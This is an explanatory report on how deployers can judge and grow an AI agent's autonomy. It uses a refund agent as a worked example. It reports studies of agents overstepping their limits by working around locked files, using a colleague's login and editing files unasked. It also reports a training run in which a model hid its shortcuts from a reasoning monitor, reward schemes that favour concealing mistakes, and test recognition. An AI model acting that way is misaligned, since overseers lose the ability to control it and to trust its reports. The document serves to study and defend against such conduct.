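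The framework measures an agent's record in weeks rather than cases. If an agent made 20 recommendations in four weeks and all were accepted, that would show only that it is right at least 86% of the time. The 95% figure may also be arbitrary, because Jarmak traces a similar cutoff to a practitioner's article that reports no supporting measurement.

The accuracy requirement measures reliability, so an agent that never escalates could easily reach Senior if few requests called for escalation. A critical incident may reveal poor judgment, but eight weeks without one proves little, because an agent that averages one a year would have an 86% chance of causing none in that time.

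Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which a government agency, nonprofit or company certifies the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The certifier would then run private tests. The certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and setting, and the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them.

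An outside tester has less reason than the developer to rate the agent too favorably. But the certificate, like the assisted evaluation, shows how much the agent involves its user, not how reliable it is or how good its judgment is. Feng and colleagues suggest using the certificate in a broader argument for safety. That argument would need separate evidence that the agent consults its user at the right moments.

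*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes scoring an agent's judgment. It is one author's draft for an internet standard and has not been adopted. Under the proposal, an agent earns credit when it escalates a decision and a person stops or redirects the action. The system can recommend a promotion only after at least 20 sessions have contributed to each of the agent's five scores, and a person must then approve it. If the refund agent handled one request per session and escalated 2% of them, it would need about 1,000 sessions to reach 20 escalations.

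Three details of the scoring would mislead a deployer:

- If the agent guesses when it should have asked, it loses credit only if it had recorded its own uncertainty. A confidently wrong agent can miss many escalations without lowering its judgment score.
- If a person approves an escalated action within 30 seconds, the agent loses a little credit for asking about something trivial. But the person may have answered quickly because the agent asked a clear question.
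- If nobody answers an urgent escalation, the agent loses a lot of credit, even though asking may have been right.

Planted cases would fix the first problem, because the company would know in advance which requests needed a person.

**Verified claims.** *Soei* (2026) proposes levels for coding agents that depend partly on honesty. Before an agent can hand back work without approval at each step, every claim it makes about the work must be either verified or flagged as unverified. Meeting this requirement is evidence that the agent truthfully reports what it has and hasn't done, which is one part of judgment, but it doesn't show whether the agent should have started the work.

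### A promotion rule for the refund agent

The following rule requires both skill and judgment.

| Part of the rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Work covered | Refunds of up to $50 for lost parcels, when both delivery records agree |
| Current permission | An employee approves every refund |
| New permission | The agent pays without approval, up to $1,000 a day, for 30 days. An employee reviews the payments the next day. |
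| Skill | Employees check the next 473 refunds the agent proposes and find at most one with the wrong amount, payee or decision |
| Escalation | In 93 planted cases that need a person, the agent escalates at least 92 before sending money, and correctly names the problem |
| Needless escalation | The agent pays at least 88 of the 93 unaltered originals without asking |
| Scope | The logs of all these cases show no action that crosses a stated limit |
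| Planted cases | Each comes from a different past request. They include conflicting records, missing details, contradictory instructions, failed tools and suspected fraud. |
| Sign-off | The manager responsible for refunds reads the results and approves the promotion |
| If the agent fails | It keeps its current permission. The company changes the agent before testing it again, and uses new cases. |

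The new permission doesn't cover requests with conflicting records, but the agent still has to recognize them, so the planted cases include them. The skill test supports an error rate of at most 1%, and therefore the $1,000 daily budget. The escalation test shows that the agent catches at least 95% of cases like the planted ones. The limit on needless escalation is looser because a needless question costs only $10. The agent paid 88 of the 93 originals, which shows that it asks needlessly about at most 11% of such requests.

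The company changes a failed agent before retesting it because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. An agent that just misses the standard has about a 5% chance of passing a single test, but about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three.

The rule is strict even for good agents. An agent whose error rates are a fifth of the limits has about a 58% chance of passing both the skill test and the escalation test on the first attempt. The company could raise that chance to about 86% by checking 773 refunds and 153 planted cases and allowing up to three errors in each group.

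Agent A settled 1,000 requests alone and got 40 wrong, so it would almost certainly fail the skill test. It would also fail the escalation test because it never escalates a request. Agent B got 10 wrong out of the 910 it settled alone. At that rate it would make about five errors in 473 refunds, so it would probably fail the skill test too. But the company could still offer B a smaller budget. If those 910 refunds were of the kind the rule covers, B's record supports an error rate of at most about 1.9%, which is low enough for a budget of about $530 a day if B also passes the tests of judgment.

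## How well human reviewers judge an agent's trustworthiness

The promotion rule for the refund agent counts only the errors that employees notice in 473 refunds. A manager then reads the results and decides whether to trust the agent. Both steps can go wrong if people misjudge the agent or stop paying attention.

### Trust that matches the agent

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted its automated navigation too much and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after the system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. People can also trust a system too little, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers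 that could have helped them.

A manager's trust can be right on average and still be a poor guide. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. If the refund agent's error rate rises from 1% to 10% and the manager's confidence hardly changes, the manager's trust has poor resolution. Trust can also be more or less specific. A manager with specific trust relies on the agent when the delivery records agree but not when they conflict, and becomes more cautious after the company changes the model.

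The company can measure how well calibrated its reviewers' trust is by asking them to predict how many errors the agent will make in its next 100 refunds where the records agree and its next 100 where they conflict, then auditing those refunds. Suppose the reviewers predict one error in each group, and the audit finds one where the records agreed and 20 where they conflicted. Their trust is well calibrated when the records agree but far too high when they conflict.

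Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. An employee may approve a refund because 60 more are waiting, whatever they think of the agent. An approval log therefore records reliance and is only indirect evidence of trust.

### Ability, integrity and benevolence

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who studied trust within organizations, name three qualities that make a person seem trustworthy. Ability is competence in a particular field, so a manager might trust a technical expert with an analysis but not with the first call to an important customer. Integrity means following principles that the trusting person accepts. Benevolence means wanting to help that person for reasons other than profit, as a mentor wants to help a protégé.

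Lee and See match these qualities to three kinds of information about a machine. The last column lists what a deployer could look for in an agent.

| Quality in a person | Information about a machine | Evidence from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what it does and how reliably | The amount and payee are correct |
| Integrity | Process: how it works and whether its methods suit the situation | It keeps to stated limits, and its reports match the log |
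| Benevolence | Purpose: whether people are using it as its designers intended | It pays a valid claim even when rejecting it would close the case sooner |

A deployer can look for behavioral evidence of an AI agent's integrity and benevolence without settling whether it has principles or wishes anyone well. Mayer and colleagues count consistent behavior, and a match between words and actions, as signs of integrity, and a harness can log both. Benevolence is harder to assess this way, and a friendly tone is no evidence for or against it, but a deployer can test whose interests the agent's choices serve when interests conflict. For example, it could offer a shopping agent two equally good hotels, the more expensive of which pays the agent's developer a commission.

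Both works treat judgment as a form of ability. Knowing when to ask fits that description, but staying within the task and admitting what was left undone are closer to integrity. A reviewer who checks only whether the refunds are correct will learn little about either.

Mayer and colleagues also warn against confusing trust with predictability. A boss who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is predictable, but they will not risk bringing it. An agent's behavior may also be predictable because of outside controls, such as a $50 spending cap in the harness.

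### Why reviewers stop looking

Complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't eliminate it. An employee who reviews an agent's refunds while answering the phone therefore provides worse evidence of the agent's trustworthiness than one who does nothing else during the review.

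Asking employees how much they trust machines is a poor way to choose reviewers. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire noticed 53% of the automation's failures, while those who scored low noticed 19%.

Approval fatigue comes instead from the number of requests. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but a perfect reviewer would do the same if 93% of the proposed actions were sound. To tell whether users are careless, one would need to know how many of the unsound actions they accepted.

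Skimming can be sensible when errors are rare. If checking a refund takes $1 of an employee's time and a wrong refund costs $50, checking saves money only if it catches an error in more than 2% of refunds. Checking every refund from an agent with a 1% error rate therefore costs more than it saves. But if employees quietly stop checking, their approvals are no longer evidence that the rate is still 1%. The company would do better to check a random sample properly and approve the rest without checking.

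### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but also interrupt more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in more than 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with about 9% for experienced users.

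Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users have changed how they supervise. Users who approve each action have little reason to interrupt, while those who let the agent run must step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic adds that experienced users may have better instincts about when to step in. Among its own employees, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. On this reading, users trust the agent more because its performance has improved.

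The same figures could also reflect habit. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Only 32% of all interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% share holds for experienced users, they correct or inform the agent in about three turns out of 100.

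Factors other than trust and habit may also explain the pattern. Anthropic points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also defaulted to manual approval at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting. The study covered accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than others to let the agent run from the start.

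Anthropic could tell better-placed trust from habit only if it knew what share of the agent's mistakes users stop. Suppose the agent goes wrong in ten turns out of 100. Experience has made people better supervisors if new users' five interruptions stop two of those mistakes and experienced users' nine stop six, but not if the nine also stop only two. Following the same people over time would also help, by showing whether they turn on automatic approval mainly for work in which mistakes are rare or easy to undo.

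Anthropic's data on other companies' agents give some reason to doubt that people judge an agent's trustworthiness well. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. This is an understandable reason to supervise less, but it isn't evidence that agents deserve more trust on complex tasks.

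### Convincing work with hidden defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice errors in work that looks finished. The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but broke a requirement in the other two. Participants had been warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

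Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which counts against the idea that people develop good instincts just by using agents a lot.

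A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came right after a visible failure, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When they had done one correct task in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may explain part of the gain, but showing reviewers what they missed is cheap enough for any company to try.

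The time participants spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they had found the defect than their confidence, which was a poor one. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. A company that logs review times can recheck approvals that followed unusually short reviews.

If the refund company's employees also noticed only 39% of errors, their 473 checks would support an error limit of about 2.5% instead of 1%. The agent's budget would then fall from $1,000 a day to about $400. Refunds are simpler than code, so the employees may do better, but the company can't assume they notice every error.

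*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that works in a web browser. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two. In another task, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In a later study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

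The researchers then designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent. The group was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Still, a company should test a new review screen with known errors before relying on it, because employees may like the screen and feel more confident without catching more errors.

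*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing finished work, and should supervise agents while they work. The browser experiments suggest watching the work isn't enough by itself, because people can be reassured by a process that looks sensible even when the result is wrong. Reviewers should compare the agent's account with the actual cart, file or payment.

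### Rules that users write themselves

These experiments mostly concern mistakes in the work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to testing whether people notice poor judgment. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant for one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 11 actions that were necessary for the day's tasks and seven that went beyond them, such as reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

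One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and left the other ten, including all seven oversteps, for the group to decide. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| How people supervised | People | Prompts per person | Oversteps approved when prompted | Oversteps blocked in total |
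|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Answered a model's referrals | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest oversteps. Their difference from the first group remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the second group did not. All three groups allowed nearly all the necessary actions.

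The rules had little effect because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. They approved 133 of the 148 oversteps that went ahead in this group. Even for private data, where "never" would have blocked two oversteps and no necessary action, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". It was understandable that they put off deciding, since they didn't know what would come up that day.

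This group may have approved more because people who had already written rules felt protected and read the prompts less carefully, but Yan didn't test that. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so asking users whether they feel in control would not have revealed the weaker protection.

Nobody's money or messages were at risk, which may have made people careless. Approvals were also not always mistakes. When the system asked 31 rule-writers about calling the airport to confirm a flight, all of them said yes. Their approval authorized the call, and many travelers would welcome it.

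The permission system, not the assistant, prompted users for approval. The assistant had attempted the action without first checking whether the user would agree, so an approval is no evidence that it could recognize the limits of its authority. In the group that reviewed every action, people denied about 27% of the assistant's actions, although 39% went beyond the task. A company that counted only denials would have overestimated how trustworthy the assistant was.

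### A good agent or an inattentive reviewer

The share of an agent's outputs that people correct depends on both the agent and the reviewers. If reviewers never "correct" something that was right, then

correction rate = error rate × share of errors that reviewers notice

Suppose employees correct 20 of 1,000 refunds. That could mean any of the following:

| Wrong refunds | Share that employees notice | Corrections |
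|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 20 |
| 50 | 40% | 20 |
| 200 | 10% | 20 |

If the correction rate drops from 4% to 2%, the agent may be making half as many errors, or the reviewers may be noticing half as many. The company needs evidence of how well the reviewers catch errors to tell which.

The company can estimate how many errors its employees miss by planting some. Suppose it adds 50 refunds with a wrong payee or amount to their queue and blocks these refunds in the payment system so that no money goes out. If the employees catch 20 of the planted errors, they notice about 40% of errors, so the 20 real errors they corrected suggest about 50 wrong refunds in total. With only 50 planted errors, the estimate is rough, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 72. The planted errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones. A payee called "Test Customer" would make the employees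 look far more attentive than they are. If attention fades as quickly as it seemed to in Dissanayake's experiment, planting a few errors every day will measure it more accurately than planting a large batch once a year.

A second reviewer can provide an estimate without any planted errors. Suppose two employees separately check the same 1,000 refunds. The first finds 12 errors and the second finds ten, with six in common. The first employee therefore found six of the second's ten, or 60%. If the first employee notices 60% of all errors, the 12 they found imply a total of 20:

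total errors ≈ 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the employees found 16 different errors, so about four escaped both. This estimate assumes that the employees miss errors independently, which is doubtful when both read the same fluent explanation from the agent. If they tend to miss the same errors, the true total is higher than estimated.

Blind samples prevent the agent's wording from influencing the review. The company picks 100 approved refunds at random and gives another employee only the customer's request and the company's records, without the agent's decision, its explanation or the first reviewer's verdict. The employee decides each case, and when the decision differs from the agent's, a third person works out who was right, since the employee can also make mistakes. If all 100 decisions match the agent's and are correct, the company can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the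 approved refunds are wrong. This check takes the most time per case because someone has to redo the work.

If the reviewers do badly, the company has learned little about the agent, and should not promote it because they approved its work or penalize it for their mistakes. The company could give the reviewers fewer refunds to check per hour, free them from other work while they check, and show them the errors they missed. It should then plant new errors to see whether they notice more, and restart the count of 473 refunds.

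## Whether conduct in tests predicts conduct after the permission is granted

The main objection to any probation is that the agent may behave worse once it has the permission. Even reviewers who caught every error would see only how the agent behaves while people are deciding whether to trust it.

Suppose the refund agent escalated 92 of its 93 planted cases and was promoted. In the following months, employees find 30 real requests that needed a person, and the agent had escalated only 20 of them. An agent that escalated 95% of such requests would have about a one-in-a-million chance of missing ten or more out of 30, so the company can rule out bad luck and conclude that something differs between the test and the work.

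| Possible cause | Example | How the company could check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recognized the test | Every planted request came from a customer account opened the same day | Build a new test from real conversations and compare the results |
| Someone trained the agent on the measure | The developer rewarded phrases that sound careful, and the company counted the same phrases | Score what the agent did, using a measure nobody trained it on |
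| The work included situations the test lacked | Most of the missed requests came through another agent | Sort the missed requests by type |

### Recognizing a test

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, warn that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, may change how capable models behave. They cite a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. Models can recognize tests partly because testers often have another AI model invent the whole scenario, including the user, the files and the project's history. That model may contradict itself or include details that look fake.

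A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would in real use. But if it thinks a customer is fictional, it might be more careful because it expects a grade, or less careful because nobody can lose money. To measure the effect, researchers would have to put the same model in the same situation with and without the clues that it is a test.

Developers can avoid the problem by watching real use. Anthropic and OpenAI have found overeager actions by monitoring their internal traffic, but independent testers can't see it. A deployer has its own logs, but only after the agent has started work.

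### Continuing a real session

Lim and Neo's method, Continuation Audits, starts from a real session so that a model has much less to invent. It works as follows:

1. The researchers collect records of real coding sessions and convert them to a common format.
2. They describe a situation that might lead an agent to overstep, such as a locked file that the agent needs to edit.
3. A model finds a point in each session where that situation could naturally arise. The researchers keep everything before that point and drop the rest.
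4. A second model, the auditor, continues the session. It writes the user's messages and the results of tool calls, and the agent under test responds, for up to three exchanges.
5. A judge model reads the whole session but scores only what the agent did after the cut.

The researchers took 100 sessions from a public collection and used each one to test three agents in three situations, for 900 audits in total. To check realism, they had a judge compare 90 of the audits with a separate set of 30 real sessions and say which looked more real. A third of those real sessions contained misbehavior, so that the judge couldn't identify an audit by misbehavior alone.

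The judge preferred the audits 42% of the time, the real sessions they continued 43% of the time, and scenarios invented from scratch 29% of the time. The audits were therefore about as convincing as the real sessions, although all 90 audits came from just ten sessions.

No agent in the 900 audits stated outright that it was in a test. Five raised the possibility, including Kimi K3, which considered whether a locked file was part of a "test/sandbox mechanism". The scan that found these five also flagged one of 100 unaltered real sessions.

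These counts cover only what the agents wrote. An agent that recognized the test and didn't mention it would count as unaware, so the low numbers are weak evidence that the agents were fooled. The realism scores are better evidence because they don't depend on what an agent admits. But the judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a low-cost model, and a more capable agent might notice clues it missed.

### A different weakness in each model

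The next table shows how many of the 100 audits in each situation led to an overstep.

| Situation | Overstep | Range across the three models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions | The agent edits files | 6 to 31 | Kimi K3 |
| The agent's login fails, and a colleague's is within reach | It uses the colleague's login | 1 to 6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| The file it needs to edit is locked | It works around the lock | 87 to 94 | GPT-5.6 Terra |

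Each model had the highest rate in one situation, but only Kimi K3's lead is large enough to be convincing. It edited files in 31 audits in which the user had only asked questions, compared with 15 for the next model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of those edits were minor. A person who checked ten of the judge's verdicts disagreed with three, each time because the agent had changed only comments or documentation. The other two leads could be due to chance. In some audits, the agent never came across the colleague's login.

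The high rates of working around the locked file are also less alarming than they look, because an agent could reasonably think the lock was a fault. Lim and Neo therefore repeated those audits with a written rule against editing locked files. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never worked around the lock, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 audits. A deployer considering Kimi K3 would want to enforce the rule in the harness.

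The refund company already takes its planted cases from past requests. It could make them more realistic by having the agent continue the real conversation from just before the decision. If the same model wrote the original conversation, the company would avoid one weakness of Lim and Neo's study, in which three models from other developers continued sessions that Claude Code had begun. An agent may notice that it didn't write the earlier messages, and Lim and Neo didn't measure whether this changed its behavior.

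The study shows that the audits look real, but not that they predict what agents do at work. To test that, researchers would need to compare each model's rate in the audits with its rate in real sessions containing the same situations.

### Training on the measure

A model can also do well on a test because its developer trained it on whatever the test measures. This is harmless if the training improves the conduct itself. Trinh and colleagues' model, for example, asked more useful questions after they rewarded it for useful ones. But training may improve only the visible signs of good conduct.

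Google found a clear example in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer. Taking a shortcut means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

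If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions are proportional to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google used a small run that was not part of any product, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other models.

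The example also makes the low count of test awareness in Lim and Neo's audits less reassuring, because it shows that a model can mention something less while still doing it just as often.

### Rewarding visible caution

A deployer who wants good judgment may instead reward the appearance of it. Suppose the refund company gives its agent credit for writing "I checked both delivery records", and a developer trains the agent on that credit. The agent can then earn more credit by writing the sentence more often, whether or not it checks the records. The company should look in the log to see whether the agent opened both records.

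Penalties for admitted mistakes can do similar damage. Suppose the agent loses ten points for every mistake the company knows about, and reviewers notice 40% of the mistakes it doesn't report. The agent then loses ten points for each mistake it reports but an average of four for each one it doesn't, so training on these points would favor silence. To make honesty the better policy, the company would have to take away more than 25 points for each unreported mistake that reviewers notice, since 40% of 25 is ten. It could also leave admissions out of the score and use them only to find problems.

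Deployers who never train a model can still face a mild form of this problem when they choose between versions. Suppose the company writes 20 versions of the agent's instructions, and the agent's true performance falls just short of the escalation standard with every one. As with repeated attempts, each version is another chance to pass by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The company should test the chosen version again on new cases before promoting it.

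### Work the test did not contain

Even if an agent doesn't recognize a test and hasn't trained for it, it can still face situations at work that the test didn't cover. In Lim and Neo's audits, the same three models overstepped in at most 6% of cases involving a colleague's login but at least 87% of cases involving a locked file. A company that tested only the login cases would have learned almost nothing about how the models act when a file is locked.

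A company might also overlook a change in who the agent works with, because the agent itself stays the same. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model. One task was to build a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

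The researchers made sure that no program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a perfect program that treated only 27 sepsis patients would cost

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. An agent either built the whole program alone or worked in a team of nine, in which one agent managed the project and divided the work among the other eight.

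The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it harmed patients, and less likely to try to fix the harm once they discovered it. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Adjusting for these three behaviors reduced the difference to four points. The adjustment doesn't prove that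 the behaviors caused the gap, since an agent that tests its program may be more careful in other ways too.

The explanation held up less well on a second task, building a news recommender that attracted readers without spreading misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety, but the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model that is safe in a team on one task will be safe on another.

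These results cover only Claude models and tasks with conflicting goals, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work. They still give a deployer good reason not to assume that an agent's record from working alone will hold when it works in a team.

### Staying in scope as a team

Agents in the teams tended to stick to their assigned parts even when they saw a problem elsewhere. A company would normally want this, and an agent that behaved this way would score well on benchmarks for overstepping. But if every agent does only its own part, there may be no agent responsible for a problem that affects the whole.

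Suppose the refund company splits the work among three agents. One reads the delivery records, one decides on the refund and one pays it. The first might forward conflicting records without comment because deciding isn't its job, and the third might pay because it assumes the second checked. Both could happen even if each agent had a clean record from working alone.

In the experiments, group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to fix any part of the program, and to have the project manager write a shared document of safety requirements. This usually brought teams close to the level of a single agent, though Opus 4.6 teams remained eight points behind on the recommender.

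The refund company could also name a lead agent, which would need only the authority to stop a payment and escalate it, not to change delivery records. The company should then run its planted cases through all three agents together and judge the team by whether it makes the payment.

### Good conduct as an investment

An agent's good conduct would also be poor evidence if the agent behaved well only to gain a permission it meant to abuse. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), an economics paper, studies this problem in people, where one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. People can show that they are reliable only through their actions, such as giving accurate information or doing useful work. But someone with bad motives can do these things too, and exploit the resulting reputation later. They give up little by behaving well on small matters and may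 gain a lot by betraying trust on a large one.

Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, work through a five-round example in which a board fills a post each round with one of two candidates. The safe candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. The other is worth 1 if he acts in the board's interest and 0 if he doesn't, and the board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he is trustworthy. With only one round, the board would pick the safe candidate.

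Suppose the second candidate is untrustworthy. He gains 3 from a round in which he holds the post and misbehaves, 2 if he holds it and behaves well, and 1 if he doesn't hold it. If he misbehaves in the first round, the board will never choose him again, so he gets 3 + 4 × 1 = 7. If he behaves well for three rounds, he gets 6 from those and can expect another 4 from the last two, which makes 10. He therefore starts by behaving well, and the board is right to choose him for the time being.

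After three good rounds, the board still thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he is trustworthy. It has learned nothing, because either kind of candidate would have behaved well. In the fourth round, an untrustworthy candidate behaves well only half the time, so good conduct finally means something. It raises the chance that he is trustworthy to

(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2

In the last round he has no reputation left to protect, so if he holds the post and is untrustworthy, he misbehaves.

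The value of a record therefore depends on whether a bad agent would have produced the same one. The earlier calculation that 300 clean refunds support an error rate of at most 1% assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did while earning the record. If the agent were behaving well to win a larger budget, 3,000 clean refunds might be no better evidence than 300.

None of the experiments described here shows an AI agent building up trust and then exploiting it. Kimi K3 worked around locked files, but it did so to finish the user's task. To exploit trust in this way, an agent would need a lasting aim of its own and a way to pursue it across sessions. A refund agent that starts every request afresh is unlikely to have either.

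Sobel's model applies more directly to the people who control an agent. The vendor of a shopping agent could have it recommend the best hotels for a year, then change its instructions to favor hotels that pay a commission.

### Raising the stakes gradually

One reply to Sobel's problem is to raise the stakes gradually. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyzes a relationship in which one side supplies information and the other, which may have hidden interests, makes decisions. If the possible conflict between them is large, the stakes should start small and grow by a factor of 4*b*² each round, where *b* measures the conflict. If *b* is 1 and there are four rounds, the rounds carry about 1%, 5%, 19% and 75% of the total stakes.

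Starting with small stakes and raising them gives a decision-maker with hidden interests a reason to behave well early on, because misbehaving would lose them the larger rounds ahead. But it also puts the most at stake in the last round, when they have no later rounds to lose. When *b* is below 1/2, the side that supplies the information does better with the opposite order, so starting small isn't always best even in theory.

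The refund company has a simpler reason to raise its agent's limit in stages. A clean record on small refunds is weak evidence of how the agent will handle large ones, even if it has no hidden interests.

### Sampling after promotion

The company should also keep checking refunds at random after it grants the permission. If it picks the sample after the agent has paid, the agent can't tell from a request whether anyone will review the refund. The company can then compare the agent's ordinary work with its test results.

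Suppose the agent pays 20 refunds of $50 a day, and its error rate rises from 1% to 10% after promotion. An employee who carefully checks ten refunds a day has an 82% chance of finding at least two errors within three days. If the rate were still 1%, the chance would be only 4%, so two errors would be a good reason to investigate. At the 10% rate, the agent would have paid about $300 in wrong refunds over those three days. If the employee checked only one refund a day, checking the same number would take 30 days, and the agent would have paid about $3,000 in wrong refunds.

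A random sample is much less useful for detecting misconduct that appears only in rare, large cases. The company should therefore check every unusually large payment and keep planting test cases.

### Capping what a record can unlock

A cap limits the damage if a record is misleading, and it also makes exploiting a good reputation less attractive. Suppose a vendor expects to earn another $12,000 from its contract with the refund company. If cheating would end the contract, the vendor would lose money by cheating once for $1,000 but come out ahead by cheating once for $50,000. A limit of $1,000 a day, with a review the next morning, keeps the possible gain well below the value of the contract.

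Even a trustworthy agent can never pay refunds above the cap by itself. If five requests a day exceed the cap and each takes $10 of an employee's time, the protection costs the company $50 a day.

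## Reducing and renewing permissions when the agent or its work changes

The refund agent's permission lasts 30 days. In that time, the developer may release a new model, or the company may hire a courier whose tracking records arrive a day late. The company should decide in advance which changes will prompt a review of the permission. Otherwise the agent keeps it until somebody notices a problem, which can take months. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name* (Vogel, 2026) cites a security firm's public list of 59 incidents with AI agents since July 2025. Half of them took 70 days or more to be discovered, and security controls detected only 11.

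### What should reopen a permission

| Trigger | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Serious error | The agent changes a delivery record to get a refund through | Require approval for every refund until someone has investigated |
| Drift in rates | Escalations fall from 2% of requests to 1% | Check whether the requests or the reviewers have changed, then run new planted cases |
| New model | The developer replaces the model | Require approval until the new model passes the tests |
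| New tool | The agent can now send email | Require approval for every email |
| New kind of task | Customers start claiming for damaged parcels | Treat these claims as separate work with no permission yet |
| Change outside the agent | The new courier's records arrive late | Require approval for that courier's parcels |

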